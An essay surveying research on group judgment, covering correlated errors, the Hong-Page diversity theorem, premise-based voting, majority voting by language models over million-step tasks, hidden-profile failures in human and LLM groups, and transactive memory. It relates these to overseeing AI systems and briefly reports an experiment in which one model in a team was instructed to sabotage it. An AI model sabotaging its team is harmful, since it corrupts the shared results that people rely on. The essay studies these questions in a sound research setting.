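Independence is harder to secure than it looks. A secret ballot stops members from influencing one another's votes, but it does not make their errors independent, because the same things may have influenced all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even heat or noise. If three reviewers rely on the same badly run animal study, they will probably all be wrong together. (Several AI systems judging the same output may have the same problem.)

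A short calculation shows how much this costs. The number of correct votes has a variance equal to the sum of the members' own variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs. If each vote has variance v and each pair has correlation r, the total is nv(1 + (n − 1)r). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the *share* of correct votes, which is the same as for a group of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

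independent judges. This is the effective number of judgments. Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent ones. A thousand such judges are worth 3.3, and no number of them is worth more than 1/r, or 3.33.

The effective number measures how much the vote varies, but it doesn't determine on its own how often the majority is right. Suppose that eleven people, each right 70% of the time, all copy one member of the group in 30% of cases and judge independently in the rest. Any two votes then have a correlation of 0.3, so the effective number of independent judges is 2.75. But the majority of the eleven is right about 86% of the time, compared with 78% for three independent judges. Arrhenius and Markström point out that negative correlations, where one member tends to be right when another is wrong, even help the majority.

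Condorcet's theorem assumes that members err independently and that each does better than chance. Holding fixed more of the influences that members share, such as the quality of the animal study, makes the first assumption more plausible. But it makes the second less plausible, because members must then do better than chance even when the study is misleading, and in that case each reviewer is likely to be wrong.

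We can avoid this problem by assuming less about competence. Members *tend to be competent* if their reliability is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. For example, they may be right only 20% of the time in some situations, as long as situations in which they are right 80% of the time are at least as common. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a limit. Suppose that the animal study is sound in 85% of cases, when each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and misleading in the other 15%, when each is right 20% of the time. A single reviewer is right 71% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 84% of the time. No majority can exceed 85%, however large the group, because adding reviewers does not make a misleading study sound. A second, separate study would probably help far more than a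 twelfth reviewer.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) extends this result from yes-or-no questions to quantities, such as the highest safe dose of the drug. The group adopts the median, the middle estimate when all are put in order. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the median of about 800 guesses at an ox's weight was 1,207 pounds, when the true weight was 1,198. A member is competent on a quantity if they have a better than even chance of not guessing too low and a better than even chance of not guessing too high, so a competent member may seldom be exactly right. If members are alike and only tend to be competent in this sense, and their errors are independent once the shared influences are fixed, the median becomes more reliable as the group grows but does not approach certainty.

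The median has two practical advantages over the average. A single wild estimate barely moves it, and a member who thinks the others too cautious cannot raise it by exaggerating. However, when a group takes the median or the majority on several connected questions separately, its answers can contradict one another. One way to avoid this is to vote only on the premises and deduce the rest. List argues in *Collective Wisdom* that a group needs coherent judgments as well as accurate ones.

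### Does diversity beat ability?

Condorcet's voters choose between given answers. When a group has to search for an answer, members who think differently may also help because they get stuck in different places. Hong and Page (2004) claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team drawn at random from a diverse pool of capable solvers can beat a team of the pool's best individual performers. Their intuition is that the best performers in a large pool resemble one another, so a team of them is little better than one of them alone. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gain to how different problem-solving tools combine.

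In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver is a rule that takes any starting solution and either improves it or leaves it alone. The members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can make a further improvement. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers:

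| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, and the other two solvers reach 0.69 each. If two copies of solver 1 start at a, they stop at b. Solver 1 and solver 2 together go from a to b to c to d, and they find the best solution from every starting point.

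The theorem needs all of the following assumptions:

- All solvers value the solutions in the same way, one solution is best, and no two have equal value.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver's second attempt adds nothing to its first.
- Every solver, including the best one, fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one solver can make an improvement.
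- One solver has the highest average performance, without a tie.
- The pool can contain any number of copies of each solver.

It follows that, with probability one, there is some pool size and team size for which the random team outperforms the team of the best individuals. A short proof starts from the fact that all the solvers together must reach the best solution, since somebody can always improve on anything less and nobody makes it worse. A large enough random team will include all of them. If the pool is large enough, the team of the best consists only of copies of the single best solver. Together they do no better than that solver alone, who by assumption sometimes fails.

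In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She showed that their theorem was false as first stated because they had left out the assumption that no two solutions are equally good. If solutions b and c have the same value, one solver may move the group from b to c and another may move it back, so it never reaches the better solution d. She also considers the theorem trivial.

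Defenders of the theorem can accept this small repair and still deny that an easy proof makes a result unimportant. According to Romaniega, the published replies to Thompson deal particularly with the computer simulations that accompany the theorem. One reply is that the random teams in those simulations succeed because they are varied, not because they were chosen at random.

Romaniega agrees with Thompson and develops the objection about copies. In the model, a million Einsteins achieve exactly what one Einstein does, whereas real Einsteins would divide the work or continue where a colleague left off. The ban on ties also matters, because if two different solvers tied for first place, the team of the best might include both, and together they might solve everything. So the theorem compares a varied team with copies of one solver, and few real teams of top performers are that uniform.

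In Romaniega's own example, two weaker solvers with different blind spots can beat the strongest one, solver 1. Solvers 2 and 3 together get from a or b to c, which gives them an average of 0.81, against 0.75 for solver 1. In this respect the example supports Hong and Page more than Romaniega allows, since he writes that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it.

How often this happens depends on the problem. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes the simulations, in which the solutions are points on a circle with random values and each solver searches clockwise by its own rule, such as looking two, five and eleven places ahead. Varied teams of middling solvers did better than teams of the top performers. But when neighbouring points have unrelated values, a rule that does well on one circle has little advantage on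 the next. So the top performers' success on one particular problem was hardly expertise in the ordinary sense, which carries over to new problems of the same kind.

Later simulations replaced the random values with smoother ones, so that good solutions tended to lie near other good solutions. Success on one problem then better predicted success on the next, and teams of top performers won when the other settings were unchanged. Adding more possible search rules shifted the advantage back to varied teams. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* similarly lists a rugged rather than smooth landscape and a large number of available rules among the conditions under which random teams are more varied than teams of experts. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but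 that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

These simulations still assume that every member recognises an improvement on sight, which is the most doubtful assumption for partial experts. If the chemist proposes a purer process that leaves a different trace impurity, the cardiologist and the statistician cannot tell whether the new process is better. Experiments give some reason to worry about this. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research showing that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems.

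### One vote on the whole drug report

Pooling judgments on a shared question is enough to make a group competent when each member can judge the whole question somewhat better than chance and the members make different mistakes. The three checkers of the drug report don't meet the first condition, and their pooled judgment can be bad even when each is excellent at their own job.

Suppose half of the reports the checkers see are sound, and the other half each contain one serious flaw, equally likely to be in the chemistry, the heart data or the statistics. A checker whose own field contains the flaw votes to reject the drug 95% of the time. A checker whose own field is sound votes to approve it 95% of the time, whatever is wrong elsewhere. Each checker's vote is right 65% of the time. The majority is right on 99% of the sound reports but only 9% of the flawed ones, or 54% overall, which is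 worse than any single member. When the flaw is in the chemistry, the chemist usually sees it but loses the vote to two colleagues who have correctly found nothing wrong in their own fields. With a hundred checkers from each field, the majority would approve practically every report, including the flawed ones.

These checkers meet most of Dietrich and List's conditions. Their errors are independent once the facts about the report are fixed, and each of them tends to be competent. They violate the assumption that members are alike, which Dietrich and List make for convenience. That assumption can be relaxed if members are competent on average in every situation, but on a flawed report these three are right only 35% of the time on average. Weighting their judgments does not help either, because nobody knows in advance which field contains the flaw, so all three deserve the same weight.

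The group does better with the same votes if it rejects the drug whenever at least one checker objects. It then catches 95% of the flawed reports and approves 86% of the sound ones, so it is right 91% of the time. This rule works because it treats the chemist's vote as a verdict on the chemistry rather than on the drug, so the three checkers are in effect answering different questions.

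## Dividing a question into assigned sub-tasks

Letting any one checker's objection block the drug is a simple form of a procedure that List compares with alternatives in *Group knowledge and group rationality*. List calls the claims about the parts premises and the overall claim the conclusion. Here the premises are that the chemistry is sound, that the heart data show no danger and that the statistics are correct. The conclusion is that the drug may enter human trials, which is assumed for now to be true exactly when all three premises are.

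### Voting on the conclusion or on the premises

Suppose nine reviewers check the report, and each judges any premise correctly 70% of the time. Their errors are independent across reviewers and premises.

In the *conclusion-based procedure*, each reviewer decides individually whether to approve the drug, and the group votes once. A reviewer approves a sound drug only after judging all three premises correctly, which happens 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. A majority of the nine therefore approves a sound drug only 16% of the time. Adding reviewers would lower this figure, because Condorcet's theorem implies that larger groups are less likely to reach the right answer when each member is right less than half the time. List calculates that larger groups get better at recognising a sound drug only if members are right about each of the three premises more than 79% of the time.

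In the *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on each premise and deduces the conclusion from the results. A majority of nine is right on a given premise 90% of the time, so the majority is right on all three premises about 73% of the time.

The *distributed premise-based procedure* divides the group among the questions. Three reviewers vote only on the chemistry, three on the heart data and three on the statistics. If specialising makes each reviewer right 85% of the time, a majority of three is right 94% of the time, and all three majorities are right about 83% of the time.

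| Procedure | Approves a sound drug | Rejects a drug with one false premise |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 34% | 85% |
| Nine vote on the conclusion | 16% | over 99% |
| Nine vote on each premise | 73% | 92% |
| Three specialists vote on each premise | 83% | 95% |

Voting on the conclusion keeps out nearly every bad drug, but so would rejecting everything.

The last column is higher than the 73% and 83% because a verdict can be right even when the group misjudges a premise. If the chemistry is bad, the group may correctly reject it but also wrongly reject the statistics, and rejecting the drug is still correct. The group may even accept the bad chemistry and reject the drug over a statistical mistake that isn't there. The manufacturer then redoes its statistics and resubmits the drug with the same bad chemistry. Anyone who scores a group only on its verdicts will therefore overrate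 it.

Specialising gives each premise better judges but fewer of them. List proves that there is always a break-even accuracy above which the smaller group of specialists beats the whole group of non-specialists. For these nine reviewers it is about 0.805. List describes the necessary improvement as typically small, which is true when people start near chance. With 51 people and three premises, going from 0.52 to just over 0.534 is enough. But people who start at 0.75 need to reach about 0.878, which means halving their error rate, so a group of good all-rounders may do better if everyone judges every premise.

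Partial experts often guess when a question falls outside their own field. In a group of nine, each of three premises might have three specialists who judge it correctly with probability 0.85, while the other six members guess at random. A majority vote of all nine is then right about any one premise 78% of the time, but about all three only 48% of the time. Letting only the specialists vote on each premise raises the chance of getting all three right to 83%, even though no member has become more accurate.

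### Majorities that contradict each other

A group that votes on premises and conclusion alike can contradict itself, as reviewers A, B and C did over the purity, the dose and the trial. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that majority voting is not the only culprit. According to their theorem, no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to linked questions while also meeting three conditions:

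- It works for every combination of opinions that consistent members might hold.
- It gives all members equal weight.
- It settles each question only by the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The premise-based procedure drops the last condition, because the group votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion from the results. The distributed procedure also drops equal weight, since only the chemists' judgments count on chemistry questions. Partial experts have little reason to want equal weight. But dropping the last condition has a real drawback, because the outcome can depend on which statements the group treats as premises.

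List illustrates this with three experts who consider whether particle pollution exceeds a certain level, whether pollution above that level significantly raises the risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents face a raised risk. Expert 1 says yes to all three, expert 2 only to the pollution level, and expert 3 only to the link with disease. If the panel votes on the level and the link, a majority accepts both, so the panel must conclude that the risk is raised. If it votes on the level and the risk instead, it accepts the first and rejects the second, so it must conclude that the link does not hold. The level and the link are the natural premises here, but List accepts that other cases may have no natural choice. The result also depends on which specialists are assigned. If expert 1 decides the level and expert 2 the link, the panel finds no raised risk, but it finds one if expert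 3 replaces expert 2.

Whoever draws up the sub-tasks can therefore steer the answer, and so can members who are willing to lie. List borrows an example from the political theorist Jon Elster about the French Constituent Assembly of 1789. Roughly two-thirds of its members wanted a stable regime, and roughly two-thirds thought that a second chamber would provide one, but only a third held both views and so wanted a second chamber. Honest votes on the two reasons would have produced a chamber that most members opposed, so its opponents would have had a motive to misreport their views. Dividing the group makes this kind of lie more effective. If all nine reviewers vote on the chemistry, it takes five dishonest ones to settle the verdict by themselves, but if only three chemists vote, two are enough.

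### Long chains

The drug report has only three premises here, but some questions divide into hundreds of steps, all of which have to be right. A checker who is right about each step 99% of the time gets all of a hundred steps right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

A majority vote among three independent checkers at every step cuts the chance of an error at a step from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, and raises the chance that all hundred steps are right to about 97%. For a thousand steps, the chance that all the steps are right is about 74% with three checkers per step and about 99% with five.

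The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how reliable systems could be built from unreliable parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). His systems were circuits of simple logic gates, each of which gives a wrong output with some probability (Leverentz and Thomas, *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, 2018). With enough redundant copies, the circuit's error can be made as small as one likes. Any gate can fail, including those that compare the copies. A human group has the same problem if one person counts the votes or writes the final summary, because that person's mistakes go straight into the answer.

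The gain from voting also depends on the checkers being better than chance at every step, not just on average. Suppose each checker is right 99% of the time on 99 of the hundred steps, but only 40% of the time on the remaining one, which rests on a formula that most textbooks get wrong. Average accuracy per step is still above 98%. One checker gets everything right 15% of the time, and three checkers per step raise this to 34%. With eleven checkers per step it falls to 25%, and with 101 to about 2%, because the majority is then almost certain to choose the wrong answer at the hard step.

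### A million steps without an error

Language models have since completed a very long task by splitting and voting. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The leading models of the time, working alone, usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

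The researchers made each move a separate sub-task. For every move they asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for answers until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the right answer comes up with probability p and has a single rival, it wins this race with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

When p is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes an error at a given step about 99 times rarer, so the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The model was actually wrong only about once in a thousand short answers, and with a lead of three the system completed the puzzle without an error.

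Keeping the sub-tasks small made the voting affordable. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves seldom do. In the researchers' analysis, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each sub-task.

The puzzle suited this treatment in several ways. The researchers put a correct strategy into every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. They knew the steps in advance, and each step required only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. They could also calculate the right answer to any step, which let them measure error rates and choose k before paying for the full run. Errors seldom coincided. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. They made shared errors rarer still by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted,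 although one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

A drug report has few of these features. The cardiologist has no strategy that is sure to work, and nobody can look up the right verdict on a sample of reports beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from the insight needed to make one, and leave open whether some important problems resist division into small enough steps. In preliminary experiments, they had models propose ways to split a large multiplication and vote on the proposals, with promising results. Amplification, a scheme for overseeing AI, also splits questions repeatedly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets the million-step result as division combined with cross-checking. Its theory does not cover debates between AI agents, whose messages, like specialists' reports, can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

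*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that the method fails on a puzzle with far fewer moves. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. The researchers again supplied the strategy, isolated each step and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with eleven pieces of each colour, which takes 143 moves, but in only 16% with twelve, which takes 168. Most steps were almost free of errors, but the model was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, mainly because it lost count in a long row of identical pieces. On those steps, more votes reinforced the mistake.

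When the answers to a single step disagreed, the researchers had the model predict eight steps ahead from both the current position and the one before it, then took a vote among the overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with thirteen pieces of each colour in 76% of runs, though it generated nearly five times as much text as with simple voting. Another model, GPT-5.2, was right about its hardest step only half the time when it started there, but always right in the test when it started two steps earlier. Different models mostly had trouble with different steps, so a mixed group might also have done better. Sub-tasks can be too small for human checkers as well, since a logician who sees only one line of an argument may miss an error that would be obvious from three.

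### What the division has to get right

Careful voting on the sub-tasks cannot make up for a bad division. Together, the sub-tasks have to cover the whole question. If one report in ten describes a drug that damages the liver, and nobody is assigned to check the liver, the group will still let those drugs through, even if its answers about the chemistry, the heart and the statistics are perfect.

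Each part should also be easier than the whole for the person who gets it, but sometimes the whole is easier. For example, a reviewer who knows that a nearly identical compound killed patients in an earlier trial can reject the drug without judging any premise. A procedure that asks this reviewer only about the chemistry would leave that knowledge unused. Splitting can also remove the context that made a step easy, as it did in Checkers Jumping.

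When a question splits well, answering it in parts can take far less work. *Chapter 8*, a set of university course notes on an essay by Herbert Simon, gives his example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who can test only complete combinations must try about half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about fifty tries per dial, or 500 in all. The clicks help only because the right setting of one dial does not depend on the others.

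Few real problems divide into fully independent parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) introduced the idea of a *nearly decomposable* system, in which the links between parts are generally weaker than the links within them, but not negligible. A group can divide a problem like this and get most of the answer from people working separately, but it still has to deal with the links between parts.

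The number of links between sub-tasks depends on how one divides the task. *Dynamic groups in complex task environments* (Blanco-Fernandez, Leitner and Rausch, 2022) models a task of twelve yes-or-no decisions, divided among three specialists who do not communicate. In the simpler version, the value of each decision depends on three others, which makes 36 links. In one pattern, every link falls inside a single specialist's sub-task. If the same 36 links are scattered at random, about 26 on average will connect one specialist's decisions to another's. Dividing the drug report by subject is a reasonable attempt to keep the links within sub-tasks, while dividing it into three equal piles of pages would come closer to the random pattern.

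The rule for combining the answers must also be correct. "Approve if all three premises hold" is simple but may be the wrong rule. Suppose one drug contains 0.3% of an impurity and has a daily dose of 10 milligrams, while another contains 0.1% of the same impurity and has a daily dose of 500 milligrams. A chemist with a fixed limit of 0.2% would fail the first drug and pass the second. But patients would swallow 0.03 milligrams of the impurity a day with the first drug and 0.5 milligrams with the second, nearly 17 times as much. The acceptable percentage depends on the dose, so a good rule needs the chemist's measurement, not just a yes or no.

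### A danger that belongs to nobody

Even a division that seems to cover everything can miss a danger that arises only from two parts combined. Some drugs lengthen the time the heart takes to recharge electrically between beats, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Suppose that up to 10 milliseconds of extra time is acceptable, and that a new drug adds 6. If the factory process leaves a trace of an impurity that adds another 6, the total is 12, which is over the limit.

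The chemist reports that the amount of the impurity is within the usual limit. The cardiologist reads the animal study, which used a laboratory batch without the impurity, and reports that the tested compound adds only 6 milliseconds. The statistician finds no mistake in the calculations. All three premises are true as the reviewers understood them, yet by following the rule they approve a drug that adds 12 milliseconds. A thousand chemists and a thousand cardiologists with the same instructions would approve it too. Nobody has made an error that a colleague could correct, because nobody was assigned to ask what the impurity does to the heart.

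If the effects simply add up, a planner who foresees the problem can prevent it by limiting the compound and the impurity to 5 milliseconds each. The chemist and the cardiologist can then work separately, and no drug that passes both checks will exceed the total. This drug would fail, but so would some acceptable drugs, such as one where the compound adds 6 milliseconds and the impurity only 1.

Separate limits are much less useful when the effects do not add up. The impurity might not affect the heart by itself but block the enzyme that clears the drug from the body, so that the drug builds up to several times the tested level. Neither testing the impurity alone nor testing the pure drug at its normal dose would reveal the problem. *Simon on complexity* (2013) similarly objects to near-decomposability on the grounds that non-linear effects make it doubtful whether the influences of connected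 subsystems can be separated at all. The objection is strongest where small causes have large effects. In those cases, a weak link between two sub-tasks may matter more than anything inside either of them.

The remaining option is to assign the interaction to someone as a sub-task. Three parts form only three pairs, but twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. No organisation can assign all of them, so someone has to judge which ones matter, and that takes some knowledge of more than one field.

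*Phenomenological theory of collective decision-making* (Zafeiris, Koman and colleagues, 2016) gives a different reason to want specialists with some breadth. The researchers simulated groups of ten that faced fourteen sub-problems. Members proposed solutions and rated one another's proposals, and the group adopted the highest-rated proposal, on average, for each sub-problem. Skill took resources to acquire, and deep skill took disproportionately more. The best groups had a specialist for every sub-problem, and those specialists also knew something about several of the others. This breadth helped because members who know nothing about a subject rate proposals on it at random. The researchers also found that scientific papers tended to attract more citations when their authors had published across more fields, though citations measure attention more than correctness.

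The result depends on everyone rating everything. If a group lets only chemists judge the chemistry, it avoids most of the random ratings and has less need of breadth for this purpose. The model also treats sub-problems as independent, so it includes nothing like the impurity that affects the heart, which is where breadth would probably help the drug reviewers most. A toxicologist who knew some chemistry and cardiology could find out whether the animals received the same product the factory will make, and how any difference might affect the heart, but only if someone thought to assign the toxicologist that job.

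## Knowing who knows what and passing it on

A toxicologist whose job is to link the chemistry to the heart data can do so only if the chemist mentions the impurity and the cardiologist mentions which batch the animals received. They may not think these details are worth mentioning. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this problem with tasks called *hidden profiles*, in which the members of a group together hold enough information to find the best option, but each member's share points to a worse one.

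### Hidden profiles

Suppose the three checkers know eleven equally important facts between them, four for approving the drug (option A) and seven for sending it back (option B). All three know the four facts for A and one of the facts for B. The other six facts for B are split among them, two to each checker.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 4 shared | 1 shared, 2 known only to the chemist | A |
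| Cardiologist | 4 shared | 1 shared, 2 known only to the cardiologist | A |
| Statistician | 4 shared | 1 shared, 2 known only to the statistician | A |
| All three together | 4 | 7 | B |

The numbers come from the most extreme case in Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, with the letters swapped. Each checker sees four facts for approval and three against, so they would all vote to approve, and they would be wrong. Adding up their tallies also favours approval, by 12 to 9, because this counts every shared fact three times. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help either. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example, in which three people know the same two incriminating facts about a suspect but each knows a different exonerating one.

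The group can find the right answer only by exchanging facts, and ordinary discussion is poor at this. Stasser and Titus suggest two reasons. A fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up, and people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. The first reason alone can keep the group from the right answer. If each checker has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the chemist will hear 1.2 of the four facts that only the others know. That makes the score about 4 to 4.2, which is too close to overturn a view that everyone already shares.

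Stasser and Titus tested this with university students who met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones, and the other two had four good points each. In 18 groups every student read everything, and 83% of those groups chose A. In another 38 groups the researchers split the information, so each student read only two of A's good points but all of the bad ones. The four students together still had the full profiles, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

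The researchers had warned the students that their colleagues might have different information. In the condition where the split favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. All seven of the split groups that chose A had started with at least two members who preferred A. Other students' ratings had determined which points were good, so nobody in the group could prove that A was the right choice. This probably made it harder for a minority to win the others over.

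Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split among members than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two more findings from the meta-analysis. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of their unique information members pooled, which is large for this kind of research, but only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on unique information. So a group may be able to spend plenty of time on what everyone knows, as long as members also share what only they know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that only the amount of unshared information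 discussed affected decision quality.

Sharing all the facts isn't always enough, though. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants their own share of the information and then a written record of a discussion that contained all of it. The participants still hardly ever found the best option. People who have formed a preference seem to discount the facts against it. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments in which people who didn't learn their colleagues' preferences solved a hidden profile 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those who did. Groups that met face to face succeeded 40% of the time if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they exchanged preferences first. On this evidence the three checkers should circulate their findings before anyone says "approve", although most groups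 that shared facts first still failed.

### The same failure in groups of language models

Groups of language models have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town, and only one of them knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. On three of the tasks the researchers also tested people, who scored 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% with all the facts.

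To find out where the groups went wrong, the researchers changed how two of the models communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Free discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each shares one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option may be wrong, then all weigh the evidence | 80% | 73% |
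| Each states everything it knows at the start | 93% | 98% |

The agents could reason well enough once the facts were shared, so the problem was mostly that they didn't share them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective than making them do it. On the three tasks where the researchers tried this, accuracy rose from 23% to 47%. Adding agents didn't help. Groups of three were right 51% of the time and groups of seven 2%, although the tasks differed between group sizes. These were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

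Agents that each hold a handful of facts can easily state them all at the start. A chemist knows far too much to recite and has to guess which parts a cardiologist needs. A planner who knows in advance which facts matter can solve this by routing them to the right people. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested routing with a puzzle that has twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards, none of which is sufficient alone. With three workers holding two cards each, the system collected 36% of the decisive clues on average and found the answer 26% of the time. With four workers holding four different cards each, it collected every clue and was always right. A small model with good routing beat a much larger model without it by 58 percentage points, because reasoning cannot supply a missing clue. Han's system also checked each worker's record against the card that the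 worker had seen, but there is no equally simple way to check a chemist's judgment.

### Transactive memory

In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that couples and groups manage more knowledge than any one person can hold by remembering *who* knows what. He called this a transactive memory system. Each member keeps detailed knowledge of some subjects and a rough directory of the other members' subjects. The group has to keep the directory up to date, send new information to whoever handles that subject, and ask the right person for what it needs. For example, a chemist who finds an unfamiliar impurity doesn't need to know what it does to the heart, only that the cardiologist should be told about it.

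Liang, Moreland and Argote tested the idea in 1995 by having students assemble radios in groups of three. Some groups had trained together, while in the others each member had trained alone. A week later, every group recalled the assembly procedure and built a radio. The groups that had trained together recalled more and built better radios. The researchers also watched recordings of the groups for three signs of transactive memory: members remembering different parts of the procedure, trusting one another's knowledge, and coordinating smoothly. Differences in these signs statistically accounted for the advantage of training together.

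In later radio experiments, Moreland and colleagues trained people in groups and then reshuffled them before the test. The reshuffled groups lost the advantage of training together, so general practice at teamwork was not enough to produce it. In another experiment, people trained alone but received written information about what each of their colleagues was good at, and they did about as well as groups that had trained together. This is encouraging for the oversight of AI systems, where the checkers may never meet. A written directory may substitute for much of the shared experience, at least for a task as small as assembling a radio.

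Hidden-profile research also supports the use of a directory. Nicholson and colleagues reviewed attempts to improve group decisions, and they list greater openness about which members know what among the few measures that improved both how members shared information and what they decided. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups containing people who knew each other were the most likely to identify the right suspect when the clues were divided among members. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. Members who knew each other pooled their information, while strangers tended to add up their opinions.

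Two later meta-analyses extend beyond laboratory tasks. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, which includes transactive memory, and found that it predicted performance even after accounting for teams' behavior and motivation. Bachrach and colleagues (2019) focused on transactive memory and found that teams with more of it also tend to perform better. But many studies of working teams measure transactive memory by asking the members, and members of a successful team may overrate their coordination. The meta-analyses are therefore weaker evidence than the radio experiments that transactive memory improves performance, though they are better evidence that the link extends to other tasks.

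A directory can also be wrong or out of date. If the cardiologist leaves and a kidney specialist takes the desk, the chemist's message about the impurity may go to someone who cannot use it. Some AI systems now keep directories of this kind. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes one that records what each agent is good at and which teams have worked well, then consults these records when it assigns tasks. (The same method could decide which questions go to people and which to an AI system.)

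Knowing who the expert is doesn't guarantee that a group will listen. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put four language models in a team and let them talk freely for four rounds. On five sets of test questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member, relative to that member's score. They still fell short when told who the expert was. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Pappu and colleagues read older research as showing that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. Compromising did limit the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the team. A group that always defers to its expert would lack that protection if the expert were dishonest.

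### Overlap on the bridge of a ship

If every member knows only one subject, the group can use a directory to find whom to ask, but nobody else can notice when that person is wrong. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes a group whose knowledge overlaps more, the navigation team on a large US Navy ship. Near land, the team works out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship take compass bearings on landmarks and report them by telephone to a recorder. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship should be where the lines cross.

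Two accurate bearings are enough to fix a position. But two lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, so if one bearing is misread, the team gets a wrong position and no warning. The team therefore takes three. If all three are right, the lines nearly meet at a point, but if one is badly wrong, they usually form a large triangle.

The sailors' knowledge also overlaps. They normally start with the simpler jobs and move up, so the plotter has usually been a bearing taker and knows what the landmarks look like from the deck and which ones are easy to confuse. The shared telephone line lets several people hear each report. When a bearing sounds impossible, the plotter can ask for another sighting before the error reaches the chart. To catch such errors, the plotter must both hear the reports and have enough experience to know which ones to question.

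Many members know the simplest jobs, which the least experienced sailors do, and few know the hardest one. Most of the checking therefore covers beginners' mistakes, but few colleagues could spot an error of judgment by the senior navigator.

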